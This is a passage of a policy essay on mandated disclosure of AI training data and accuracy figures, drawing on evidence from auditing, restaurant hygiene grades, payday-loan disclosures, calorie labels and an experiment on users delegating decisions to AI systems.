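California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have done so, but Shen and colleagues found that none of the summaries was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. OpenAI said it uses public data, synthetic data, and data from partners, users and staff. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from search to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

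Vague statements like these may be all the law requires. In response to industry objections, legislators amended the bill to require "a high-level summary" of the data instead of "a description", and to accept ranges in place of exact dataset sizes. The law names no agency to enforce it, and the penalty under California's general law on unfair competition is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer also has good reason to be vague, since admitting that it used copyrighted books could lead to an expensive lawsuit. A company might similarly worry that customers would use an honest error rate against it in court.

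### The three gaps

Shen and colleagues use AB 2013 and other training data laws to describe three fallacies in the design of disclosure rules. Each fallacy leaves a gap between what legislators want and what they get.

The specification gap arises when the required information can't serve the law's purpose. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their data includes personal information, but someone who wants to know whether a model learned from her own photographs needs a way to ask whether a particular item is in the dataset. An accuracy rule has the same gap if it is meant to help buyers compare products but lets each developer choose its own test.

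The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires companies to disclose and what they actually disclose. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with American nutrition labels, which advocates of AI disclosure often cite as a model. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Consumers have no right to sue under federal law, though competitors do. In 2014, the Supreme Court let the pomegranate juice company POM Wonderful sue Coca-Cola over a drink that contained very little of the juice. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission was pursuing POM over its own health claims.

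Even if the published information is true and could be useful, it may not help users. Readers may not understand it, every available product may have the same fault, or companies may publish an accurate but unusable document, such as a list of thousands of data sources.

The enforcement gap should be narrower for accuracy figures than for training data. Nobody can reconstruct a training set from the finished model, so outsiders can rarely verify what a developer says about its training data. They can repeat an accuracy test if they have the product, the questions and the scoring method. This suggests that a regulator with a small budget should start with figures that others can reproduce. But someone must also have the money and a reason to run the checks. Vitamin content is easy to measure, yet labels were still wrong after regulators had the means to test them.

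### Who could check the figures

The developer can test its system more cheaply than anyone else and knows the most about the system's weaknesses, but it benefits from a high score. A fine for publishing false figures gives the developer a reason to be accurate only if someone else might discover that they are false.

A private auditor brings outside expertise, but if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor's next contract may depend on a favourable report. Buyers should value an auditor's reputation for honesty, but a developer looking for a good score may prefer an auditor known for leniency.

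A public laboratory earns nothing from flattering results. Its main problems are a shortage of experts and slow testing. Shen and colleagues note that government agencies employ few AI experts, and that even agencies with many scientists have found it too expensive to check large numbers of foods. A laboratory that takes three months to test a model may report on a version that the developer has already replaced.

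A developer's rivals have the strongest motive to expose an inflated score, and the large ones have the skills to do it. But rivals also have a motive to choose unfair tests, and they may keep quiet about a weakness that their own products share. A regulator could treat their evidence as a reason to investigate, but not as proof that the score is inflated.

Private organisations also test models, and some keep part of the process hidden. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of such evaluation, gives as examples Chatbot Arena, where the public writes the prompts, and the company Scale AI, which compiles its own leaderboards. If an organisation writes its own questions, keeping them secret makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from noticing bad ones. The organisation could publish old questions after retiring them. It could also disclose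 who pays for its work, which Epoch AI did not do in time for FrontierMath.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who submitted false reports.

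*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audit system produced largely worthless reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably didn't take all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half continued under the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

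- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings. The fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The effect was clearest for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while independent engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously concentrated just below the limit:

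| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Independent engineers' readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new system applied, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new system also reduced their emissions, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

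The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that each would have been much weaker alone. An auditor assigned by the regulator might still take a bribe if nobody repeats its measurements. Repeating the measurements does less good if the plant can hire a more lenient auditor next year, and neither reform works if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an honest audit. Separate, non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped.

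AI developers and their auditors may behave differently from textile factories and theirs. Gujarat's regulator also had unusually strong powers. In the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants, so an honest report could seriously harm a plant. But the conflict of interest is the same wherever the company that needs a good result chooses who will measure it. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer, assign auditors at random and pay them from those fees. Repeating an AI test should be easier than repeating a pollution reading, because emissions change from day to day, while a fixed version of a model will give similar results when tested again.

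### Punishing false claims afterwards

Regulators can also wait for a false claim and then take the seller to court or make it sign a settlement. The FTC, for example, brought a case against Workado, which advertised 98% accuracy for a detector of AI-written text that was about 53% accurate in testing. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado claimed 98% accuracy for all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that the company had trained or adjusted the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while its customers submitted marketing copy.

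The FTC's order stops the claim and also works, in effect, as a small disclosure rule for Workado. The company must keep the evidence for any future claim about how well its detectors work, and post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. It also had to email eligible customers about the settlement, and must report to the FTC on its compliance. The order lasts 20 years.

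But customers had already bought the product relying on the false figure, and the FTC's summary of the order mentions no fine or refund. The FTC filed its complaint in April 2025 and approved the final order on August 28, according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. In a market where developers replace models within weeks, a product can be gone before even a four-month case ends.

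A developer can expect to profit from exaggerating a figure whenever the extra earnings are greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If a company expects to earn an extra $1 million from a false score and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter it. If the chance rises to 50%, the penalty only has to exceed $2 million. Frequent retesting makes false scores more likely to be caught, so a regulator can deter them with much smaller fines, which matters if some developers are too small to pay large ones.

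The FTC also has to prove that a company's evidence was inadequate, and it is not yet clear what evidence an AI accuracy claim needs. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, expects it to include information about both testing and training (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*, 2025). A disclosure rule that names the test would simplify such cases, because the agency could rerun the test and compare the scores.

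### Which checks to require

The rule should make one agency responsible for enforcement and give it a budget for testing. It should also specify how developers and auditors produce the figures, because each method described above for making a product look better needs a different safeguard.

| Check | Sign that it is failing |
| --- | --- |
| Developers register official tests in advance and report every result | Every developer leads on the tests it publishes |
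| The published score comes from new questions, after the developer has fixed the version | Scores fall sharply when the questions change |
| The tester obtains the product as an ordinary customer would | Customers get much worse results on the same test |
| The regulator assigns auditors and pays them from a common fund | Audits cost less than the tests they supposedly include |
| A second tester repeats a random sample without warning | The repeated scores are usually lower |
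| The agency looks for products with no published figure | Outsiders find many more violations than the agency does |

If the law sets a minimum score or awards grades, the regulator should also look for results that bunch just above a cut-off, as the Gujarat readings bunched just below the pollution limit.

A lower score on a repeated test doesn't prove that a developer cheated. Suppose a developer reports 60% on 1,000 questions, and a second tester uses 1,000 new questions of the same difficulty. Chance alone could make the two scores differ by up to about 4.3 points (at the 95% level), so a 3-point shortfall from one developer means little. But if developers are honest, chance should raise the repeated score about as often as it lowers it, so these differences should mostly cancel out in an average. For 25 developers, the margin on the average difference is only about 0.9 points. An average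 shortfall of 3 points would therefore be strong evidence that published scores are too high across the market, even if the regulator couldn't prove that any single developer broke the rules.

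## What earlier disclosure mandates did for consumers

Even an accurate, well-chosen figure does no good if nobody uses it. Lawmakers have long required businesses to disclose loan costs, fuel economy, calories and restaurant hygiene, and studies of these rules give some idea of what an AI rule could achieve. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think lawmakers should abandon mandated disclosure because its record is so poor. The studies support part of their case, but some disclosures clearly changed what people bought.

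### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, searched the statutes of California, Illinois and Michigan and found several hundred that mandate disclosure. Such rules cover businesses from pawnshops to dog breeders. After reviewing other researchers' studies, they concluded that the rules regularly fail, and that even when they appear to succeed, their burdens usually outweigh their benefits. They accept that information can help people decide, but object to making businesses hand over a standard package of it.

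People receive too many disclosures to give any one of them much attention, according to *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, a short essay in The Regulatory Review. For example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned a mortgage form, and the new version did well in laboratory tests. But a borrower who signs a mortgage receives at least 50 forms, often more than 100 pages in all, and no single agency can shorten the stack. The essay compares people's attention to a common pasture, where every lawmaker uses a little more and none bears the damage.

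They also argue that people don't read most disclosures and wouldn't understand them if they did. The rules are supposed to help people who lack expertise, yet using the information often takes expertise. Simpler wording has not solved this so far. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of their later book, recounts that Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968 and a law to simplify it in 1980, but the same complaints returned after the financial crisis of 2008. Even people who understand a disclosure may not act on it, because many would rather not make complicated decisions.

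Lawmakers keep adding disclosures anyway. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) explains that disclosure mandates appeal to people of every ideology and that companies prefer them to stricter regulation, so the mandates often pass without opposition. The legislature can then treat the problem as solved, even if a different law would have done more good.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that a successful mandate needs an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, businesses and the public. Even if each of six steps works for 80% of the people who got through the one before, only 26% of people will end up making a better choice.

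However, a cheap rule that helps 26% of people might be well worth having. According to *Disclosure as Distribution*, a response to their article, a rule that does not fully succeed has not necessarily failed. The argument therefore depends on how much each kind of disclosure changes people's behaviour and how much it costs.

### Notices that people do not read

Privacy policies are probably the best example of disclosures that go unread, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book treats them as one of its three main cases, along with consumer loans and consent to medical treatment. Simplifying the notices may not help much. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton showed people different versions of a privacy notice and asked them to share intimate personal information. Simplified notices, including one designed like a warning label, made little or no difference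 to what people understood or were willing to share.

People seem to pay more attention to privacy information when it helps with a choice they are already making. For *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011), Janice Tsai and colleagues built a shopping search engine that showed information about each shop's privacy policy next to the search results. Participants tended to buy from shops that protected their privacy better, and some paid more to do so.

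Privacy policies are also an imperfect guide to how a quality disclosure rule would work. An essay in The Regulatory Review argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider mix up information that governments require with terms that companies write to protect themselves from lawsuits. A company has little reason to make such terms short or clear. A regulator could set a much shorter format for reporting error rates, and users would not have to agree to anything.

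### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The letter grades in Los Angeles County restaurant windows are among the easiest disclosures to read. The county had inspected restaurants for years without making them show customers the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county passed a rule requiring grade cards. From January 16, 1998, inspectors left a card after every visit, with an A for scores of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants with lower scores got a card showing the numerical score.

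*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores and tax records for 13,544 restaurants before and after hygiene grade cards were introduced. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Once a restaurant had to display its card, an A raised its revenue by 5.7%, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Revenue rose by 0.7% for a restaurant with a B and fell by about 1% for one with a C. Customers evidently noticed and acted on the cards, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that disclosure almost never works.

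Restaurants' average score also rose, from about 75 to about 90 over three years. Jin and Leslie estimate that the compulsory cards added only 4.4 points, while two changes to the county's scoring method during that time added about 10.

A restaurant's score can rise without its kitchen getting cleaner, because inspectors may become more lenient once a low grade can drive away customers. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for illnesses that people mostly catch from food. They found that the grade cards had reduced these admissions by about 20%, which became the study's best-known result.

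#### The salmonella outbreak

The hospital result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected hospital records back to 1983 and reports of salmonella back to 1964. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state a few years before the cards. Investigators traced much of it to contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across Southern California, including in places that had not changed how they graded restaurants:

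| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County (cards from 1998) | Orange County (no cards) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which the outbreak had not reached. Ho and colleagues ran the same analysis as if the other southern counties had introduced cards in 1998, and found an equally large "effect" there.

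Jin and Leslie (2019) defend the original comparison in their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They confirm that hospital admissions fell much more in Los Angeles than in central and northern California, but not significantly more than in the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. But the end of the outbreak is a simpler explanation, because Orange County's rate fell by 41% in 1998, twice as much as Los Angeles's, and both rates were already falling before Los Angeles introduced the cards.

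The cards may still have improved health. Ho and colleagues report in the working-paper version that a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions for food poisoning, so admissions vary too much for better methods to detect even a fairly large benefit. They did not re-examine the results on revenue and scores. Without the hospital figures, though, it is unclear how much of the 4.4-point rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from more lenient inspectors. The evidence that customers respond to grades is therefore stronger than the evidence that grades made them safer.

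#### What the grades cost

The history of restaurant grades suggests that lawmakers underestimate how hard disclosure is. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted grades since the 2003 study, and officials or commentators cited its hospital result in 61% of the local debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

Posting a restaurant's grade costs almost nothing, but producing the grade requires inspections. Los Angeles carried out about 75,000 in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce grades, which increased its food safety budget by about 19%. Grades can also become less informative over time. In Los Angeles, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003. The rise is good news if kitchens really improved, but it also means that a customer choosing between two restaurants will usually see an A on both.

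### Loan costs that borrowers misunderstand

American payday lenders offer small loans due on the borrower's next payday, typically for a fee of $15 to $17 per $100. Federal law requires them to disclose the cost as an annual percentage rate (APR) so that borrowers can compare loans. A $17 fee on a $100 loan for two weeks is 17%, and a year has 26 two-week periods, so the APR is about 442%.

Many payday borrowers don't take in the APR they are shown. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2009) surveyed 185 customers of a large payday lender by phone. About half said they did not know the APR of a typical payday loan, and many of those who gave an answer named a figure close to the fee, such as 15%. When asked what it would cost to borrow $300 for three months, most of those who answered gave the fee for a single pay period. These borrowers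 had signed forms showing the APR, which fits Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim that people do not understand the disclosures they receive.

But Bertrand and Morse also showed that better information could change what borrowers did. In 2008 they ran an experiment in 77 of the lender's stores, in 11 states, with 1,441 borrowers. Staff normally hand over the cash in a company envelope. On randomly chosen days, they used envelopes with one of three messages:

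- The first compared the APR of a payday loan, 443%, with 16% for a credit card, 18% for a car loan and 10% for a subprime mortgage.
- The second added up the fees in dollars. Borrowing $300 from a payday lender costs $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, while the same debt on a credit card costs $2.50 and $15.
- The third showed how many times people typically renew a payday loan before they pay it off.

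Over about the next four months, borrowers who got an ordinary envelope took out a loan in 54% of pay periods. The dollar message reduced this by about 6 percentage points, or 11%. It reduced the average amount borrowed per pay period, counting periods with no loan, by $55, compared with $38 for the APR message and $28 for the message on renewals. The dollar message had a smaller effect in the first pay period than in the second, perhaps because borrowers needed time to save enough to repay the loan. A savings planner included in some envelopes had no effect.

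A law requiring such messages might do better or worse than the experiment. Borrowers would see them on every visit instead of once. But only about a fifth of the customers staff approached took part, and some may have gone to other lenders, although the effect was just as large in a small sample of stores with no competitor nearby. A more serious limitation, according to Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), is that the lender did not change its own behaviour during the experiment. A lender forced by law to print the messages might tell its staff to play them down.

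In Bertrand and Morse's experiment, borrowers without a college education responded more strongly to disclosure than the others did. In this case, simple information seems to have helped the people who had been least likely to work out the cost for themselves. By contrast, another essay in The Regulatory Review argues that disclosure increases inequality because better-off consumers use the information and disadvantaged ones don't.

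### Information that people understand but do not act on

#### Calorie labels

The evidence on calorie labels is unusually good because researchers have run many randomised trials. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, a systematic review for Cochrane. They combined 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants and estimated that labels reduce the calories in a meal people choose by 1.8%, or 11 calories from a 600-calorie meal, with a plausible range of 6 to 15 calories. The reviewers rate this evidence as highly certain.

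They estimate a larger reduction, 35 calories, in how much people actually eat, but they have little confidence in this estimate, which comes from eight smaller studies, mostly in laboratories.

A diner would hardly notice a difference of 11 calories. Someone who had one such meal every day would choose about 4,000 fewer calories over a year, roughly two days' food. Clarke and colleagues think this could still matter for public health because a label can reach so many people. They did not assess whether restaurants and food companies change their recipes in response, so the full effect of a labelling law could be larger.

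#### Fuel costs

Allcott and Knittel (2017), in *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?*, tested much more detailed information and found no effect on purchases. They ran one experiment at seven Ford dealerships and another online, and later asked 375 buyers from the first and 1,489 from the second which car they had bought. Participants first named the cars they were considering and said how far they expected to drive. Those in the treatment groups then saw what fuel would cost them for each car, per year and over the time they planned to own it. The researchers also expressed these amounts as purchases, such as gallons of milk or tickets to Hawaii, to make them more vivid.

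Participants appear to have understood the information. In the online experiment, they had to answer a question about it correctly before they could continue. Immediately afterwards, they leaned slightly more towards the efficient cars on their list. But the information had no measurable effect on the cars people eventually bought. The results rule out, with 90% confidence, an average gain of more than 1.08 miles per gallon at the dealerships and 0.29 online. There was no significant effect even among people who had done little research or were unsure what they wanted.

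Allcott and Knittel lean towards the explanation that most buyers already knew enough and cared more about other things, though it's possible that people simply ignore fuel costs. They also acknowledge that buyers may have forgotten the fuel cost figures by the time they chose a car, or not trusted them. New cars in the United States already carry a fuel economy label, and the experiments tested what further information would add to it, so they can't show what would happen if the label were removed.

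If buyers already knew enough, ignoring the disclosure would not be a mistake. When purchases don't change after a disclosure rule, a regulator should therefore ask whether people misunderstood the figure, already knew it or had good reasons to choose as they did. For example, a programmer who knows that a model makes mistakes, and checks all its code, may sensibly ignore its hallucination rate.

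### Disclosures that mislead

A true disclosure can leave people with a false belief. Oren Bar-Gill, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein describe one way this happens in *Drawing False Inferences from Mandated Disclosures* (2019). A regulator may require a label because an ingredient is harmful, because people have a right to know what they are buying, or because an interest group lobbied for it. Consumers see only the label, and if they assume the government found evidence of harm, they may avoid a safe product. The researchers' surveys suggest that people do draw such conclusions, and the researchers see a particular risk with labels on genetically modified food.

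If a government requires labels for ten ingredients, two because they are dangerous and eight because consumers asked for the information, people who take every label as a warning will avoid eight harmless ingredients. Manufacturers may then replace those ingredients with something more expensive or less healthy.

An AI error rate, unlike a label on genetically modified food, measures something users have reason to care about. It could still mislead them if they had nothing to compare it with. Someone who reads that a medical chatbot gets 8% of questions wrong might turn to a website that publishes no error rate and is wrong more often. Error rates for several systems, or for people doing the same task, would reduce this risk.

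Disclosure can also reassure people too much. The essay that warns about inequality argues that consumers often like disclosures they never read, because they assume a company with something to hide would not reveal its terms, or that savvier customers would have driven a bad product out of the market. The essay does not measure this effect, but a regulator could test for both kinds of mistake by asking users what they infer from a draft label before making it compulsory.

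### Three replies to the critics

#### Effects on sellers

In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, Craswell (2013) argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge many disclosures by the wrong standard. A rule that changes few people's choices, and so has almost no static effect, can still have a valuable dynamic effect if it leads sellers to improve their products.

For example, suppose a company has 10,000 customers and earns $50 a year from each. If publishing a poor error rate drives away only 3% of them, the company loses $15,000 a year, so it has reason to spend up to that amount on a better product, which would also benefit the 97% who ignored the figure. Most of the studies above can't detect this benefit, because Bertrand and Morse, Allcott and Knittel, and the calorie trials gave consumers information but didn't check whether sellers improved what they offered.

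Sellers may respond to disclosure mandates even if customers can't leave. According to a third essay in The Regulatory Review, large water suppliers reduced their violations by 30% to 44% when the United States made them tell customers about contaminants, although households could do little to switch suppliers. The essay's author suggests that companies fear looking bad in public.

In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, Craswell agrees with "roughly 85%" of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say, including that lawmakers use disclosure too often and understand its pitfalls too little. Dynamic effects are hard to prove because an evaluator has to separate the effect of the law from everything else that changed at the same time. This problem later turned out to affect the Los Angeles hospital figures, which had seemed to be among the best evidence of a dynamic effect.

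#### Instructing people and influencing them

Bubb thinks Ben-Shahar and Schneider are mostly right about disclosures meant to help people deliberate. A mortgage form, for example, does little because people often decide without much deliberation. Other disclosures appeal to quick intuition to move people's beliefs or behaviour in a particular direction. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main objection does not apply to these, though Bubb has his own criticisms of them.

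Influencing people works best as a policy when the regulator knows what they should do. Regulators may know this for payday loans, but it is less clear that they do for AI. A frightening label might deter some people from relying on a bad system and others from using one that would have helped them. Bubb opposes a general presumption for or against disclosure and wants researchers to test which disclosures work.

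#### Information that fits people's routines

In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied eighteen disclosure systems, some that worked well and others that worked badly. They argue that information is most likely to change behaviour when it fits into how people already make decisions. Someone choosing a restaurant looks at its window anyway, so reading a hygiene grade card there takes no extra effort. For disclosure to lead to improvements, sellers must also notice that customers are responding and have a reason to improve.

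Los Angeles was their model case, and they relied on the study whose hospital result has since come into doubt. The study's revenue result still supports their point about customers, and so does a later experiment in San Francisco. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes how researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. An alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second.

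### Features that separate successes from failures

Information seems to work best when people see it where they make their choice. Restaurant grades, hygiene scores on Yelp and privacy information in search results all support this. But this is not enough, since car buyers at dealerships also got information while shopping and did not respond to it.

Disclosure must also give people information they don't already have. Many payday borrowers had badly misjudged the cost of their loans, and some changed their behaviour after it was disclosed, while car buyers may have already known enough. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, but the studies differ in many other ways. None of these experiments compared how the same information affected well-informed and badly informed people.

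A figure in familiar units may work better than one that readers have to interpret, though the payday experiment does not establish this. The dollar message had the largest and most consistent effect, but the differences between the three messages were small enough to be due to chance. The dollar message also compared payday loans with credit cards and made people think beyond the next payday, so the experiment can't show why it worked.

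A compulsory standard format probably helps as well. In some Los Angeles cities, restaurants received the same cards but could choose whether to display them. Scores there rose by 3.25 points, compared with 4.4 where display was compulsory. The gap is small, perhaps because restaurants expected the rule to reach them soon. Maricopa County in Arizona later let restaurants choose whether to post their grade online. Restaurants posted it after only 58% of inspections, and 48% of those that withheld it had received an A, so customers who assumed a missing grade meant a dirty kitchen would often have been wrong.

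To benefit from disclosure, people also need a better option within reach. A diner can walk to the restaurant next door, but many payday borrowers can't get cheaper credit. In one survey that Bertrand and Morse cite, 62% of payday borrowers had been turned down for a credit card. This lack of alternatives may help explain why showing borrowers the cost in dollars left most borrowing unchanged, though none of these studies tested that.

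| Feature | How firmly the evidence supports it |
| --- | --- |
| People see the information when and where they choose | Fairly firmly, from several markets, but it is not sufficient |
| It corrects something people have wrong | Moderately, from comparing very different studies |
| It uses units that people understand without calculating | Weakly, from one experiment that could not separate the reasons |
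| It is compulsory and has a standard format | Moderately, from one county with small differences and a looser comparison with another |
| People can easily switch to something better | Weakly, since no study here varied it |
| It competes with few other disclosures | Weakly, mainly from the example of mortgage forms |

Even good information changed average behaviour only modestly, by about 2% for calories, 6% for restaurant revenue and 11% for payday borrowing. A regulator who expects an AI performance figure to transform the market through users' choices alone will probably be disappointed. A change of a few percent can still justify a figure that costs little to produce, such as a calorie count, but may not justify a clinical trial for every version of an AI product.

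These percentages also come from particular designs in particular places, and the mortgage form shows how poorly a laboratory test can predict people's real decisions. A regulator could try several versions of an AI label on real users for a few months, as Bertrand and Morse did with envelopes, and require the one that led to the best choices.

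## How people use accuracy figures when choosing and relying on AI

Restaurant grades and loan costs help people choose between sellers. Users of AI also have to decide, for each answer, whether to trust the system they have chosen or their own judgement. Experiments suggest that accuracy figures help people avoid bad systems but do much less to help them use good ones well.

### Choosing from a pool with hidden lemons

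Erlei and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of how users respond to disclosures of AI quality. They recruited 330 people online, each of whom made 30 yes-or-no decisions: ten about whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems without first seeing its answer. They learned immediately whether the answer was right and earned 30 coins (about ten cents) for each right answer.

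Good systems were right 90% of the time, and lemons were right 15% of the time. The pool held three, six or nine lemons, depending on the group, and nobody told participants how many. Ten new systems appeared after every decision, so participants who found a good one could not keep using it.

The groups also differed in what they could see:

- With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names.
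- With partial disclosure, they saw each system's accuracy in testing, which was about 90% or about 65%. Every good system had the high figure, but so did a third of the lemons, which had done well in testing and would do badly on the participants' cases.
- With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of each system's training data, which exposed the remaining lemons. The researchers tried this only with nine lemons.

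#### What an accuracy label is worth

Suppose six of the ten systems are lemons. Without labels, a participant who picks a system at random has a 40% chance of getting a good one. With labels, she can pick at random from just the six systems with the high figure. Four of these are good and two are lemons, so her chance rises to about 67%.

A good system earns an average of 27 coins per decision, and a lemon earns 4.5. Based on earlier studies, the researchers assumed that people deciding alone would be right 55% of the time, which earns 16.5 coins. Without labels, people who delegate have a 40% chance of getting a good system, so they earn an average of 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins, 3 fewer than by deciding alone. With labels, the chance rises to two-thirds, and they earn ⅔ × 27 + ⅓ × 4.5 = 19.5 coins, 3 more than by deciding alone.

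| Lemons in the pool | Chance of a good system, no labels | Chance of a good system, high label | Gain from delegating, no labels | Gain from delegating, high label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 70% | 88% | +3.75 | +7.69 |
| 6 | 40% | 67% | −3 | +3 |
| 9 | 10% | 25% | −9.75 | −6.38 |

These gains follow from the paper's formula, which matches its table of expected payoffs only for six lemons. With full disclosure, delegating to a good system gains 10.5 coins in any pool. With nine lemons and only accuracy labels, a sensible participant would make every decision herself, because three of the four systems with high accuracy labels are lemons.

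#### What participants did

Accuracy labels raised earnings substantially when the pool held three or six lemons:

| Lemons and type of disclosure | Extra coins per ten decisions, compared with no disclosure | Extra right answers per ten decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, accuracy only | +36.4 | 1.2 |
| 6, accuracy only | +23.8 | 0.8 |
| 9, accuracy only | +8.0 (not statistically significant) | 0.3 |
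| 9, full disclosure | +91.4 | 3.0 |

The gains came from participants choosing better systems, and the labels did not significantly change how often they delegated. With or without labels, participants delegated roughly 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% when there were six and 33% when there were nine.

Erlei and colleagues found that labels helped less as lemons became more common, and suggest that people may have found the labels harder to use. The labels were also worth less. With nine lemons, even perfect use of the labels would add only about 3.4 coins per delegated decision. Participants delegated about a third of their decisions, so they could expect to gain at most about 11 coins per ten decisions from the labels. They gained 8, and the experiment was too small to reliably distinguish a gain of 11 coins from no gain.

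Participants were much worse at deciding whether to delegate at all. When there were three lemons, they would have earned the most by always delegating. When there were nine, those without full disclosure would have earned the most by never delegating. Participants learned little from experience, although they got feedback after every decision. Those without labels overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates hardly improved over the 30 rounds. Users who rarely find out whether an answer was right would presumably learn even less.

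Even with full disclosure, participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. By deciding the rest themselves, they lost an average of 147 coins, equivalent to about five right answers out of 30. The researchers suggest that people may have overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI for other reasons, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly did not delegate significantly more or less than others.

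#### How far the result applies to real markets

The labels in this experiment were accurate, and participants could know that exactly a third of lemons had a high label. In a real market, developers may inflate their scores, and users don't know how many do. If more than about 58% of lemons had a high label, even someone who read the labels perfectly would again lose money by delegating in the six-lemon pool. The benefit of disclosure therefore depends heavily on how well the figures are checked.

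Prices were also fixed and good systems cost no more than lemons, so participants never had to decide whether better accuracy was worth paying for, and sellers could not respond to the labels. Only 30 people had full disclosure, so the 57.7% is a rough estimate. It is also unknown how full disclosure would have worked with fewer lemons.

The lemons were also implausibly bad. They answered yes-or-no questions correctly only 15% of the time, so reversing their answers would have given 85% accuracy. If they had been as accurate as random guessing, which is right half the time, a high label in the six-lemon pool would have improved each delegated decision by about 3 coins instead of 6, and the measured benefit of labels would probably have been about half as large.

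### Correcting what users expect

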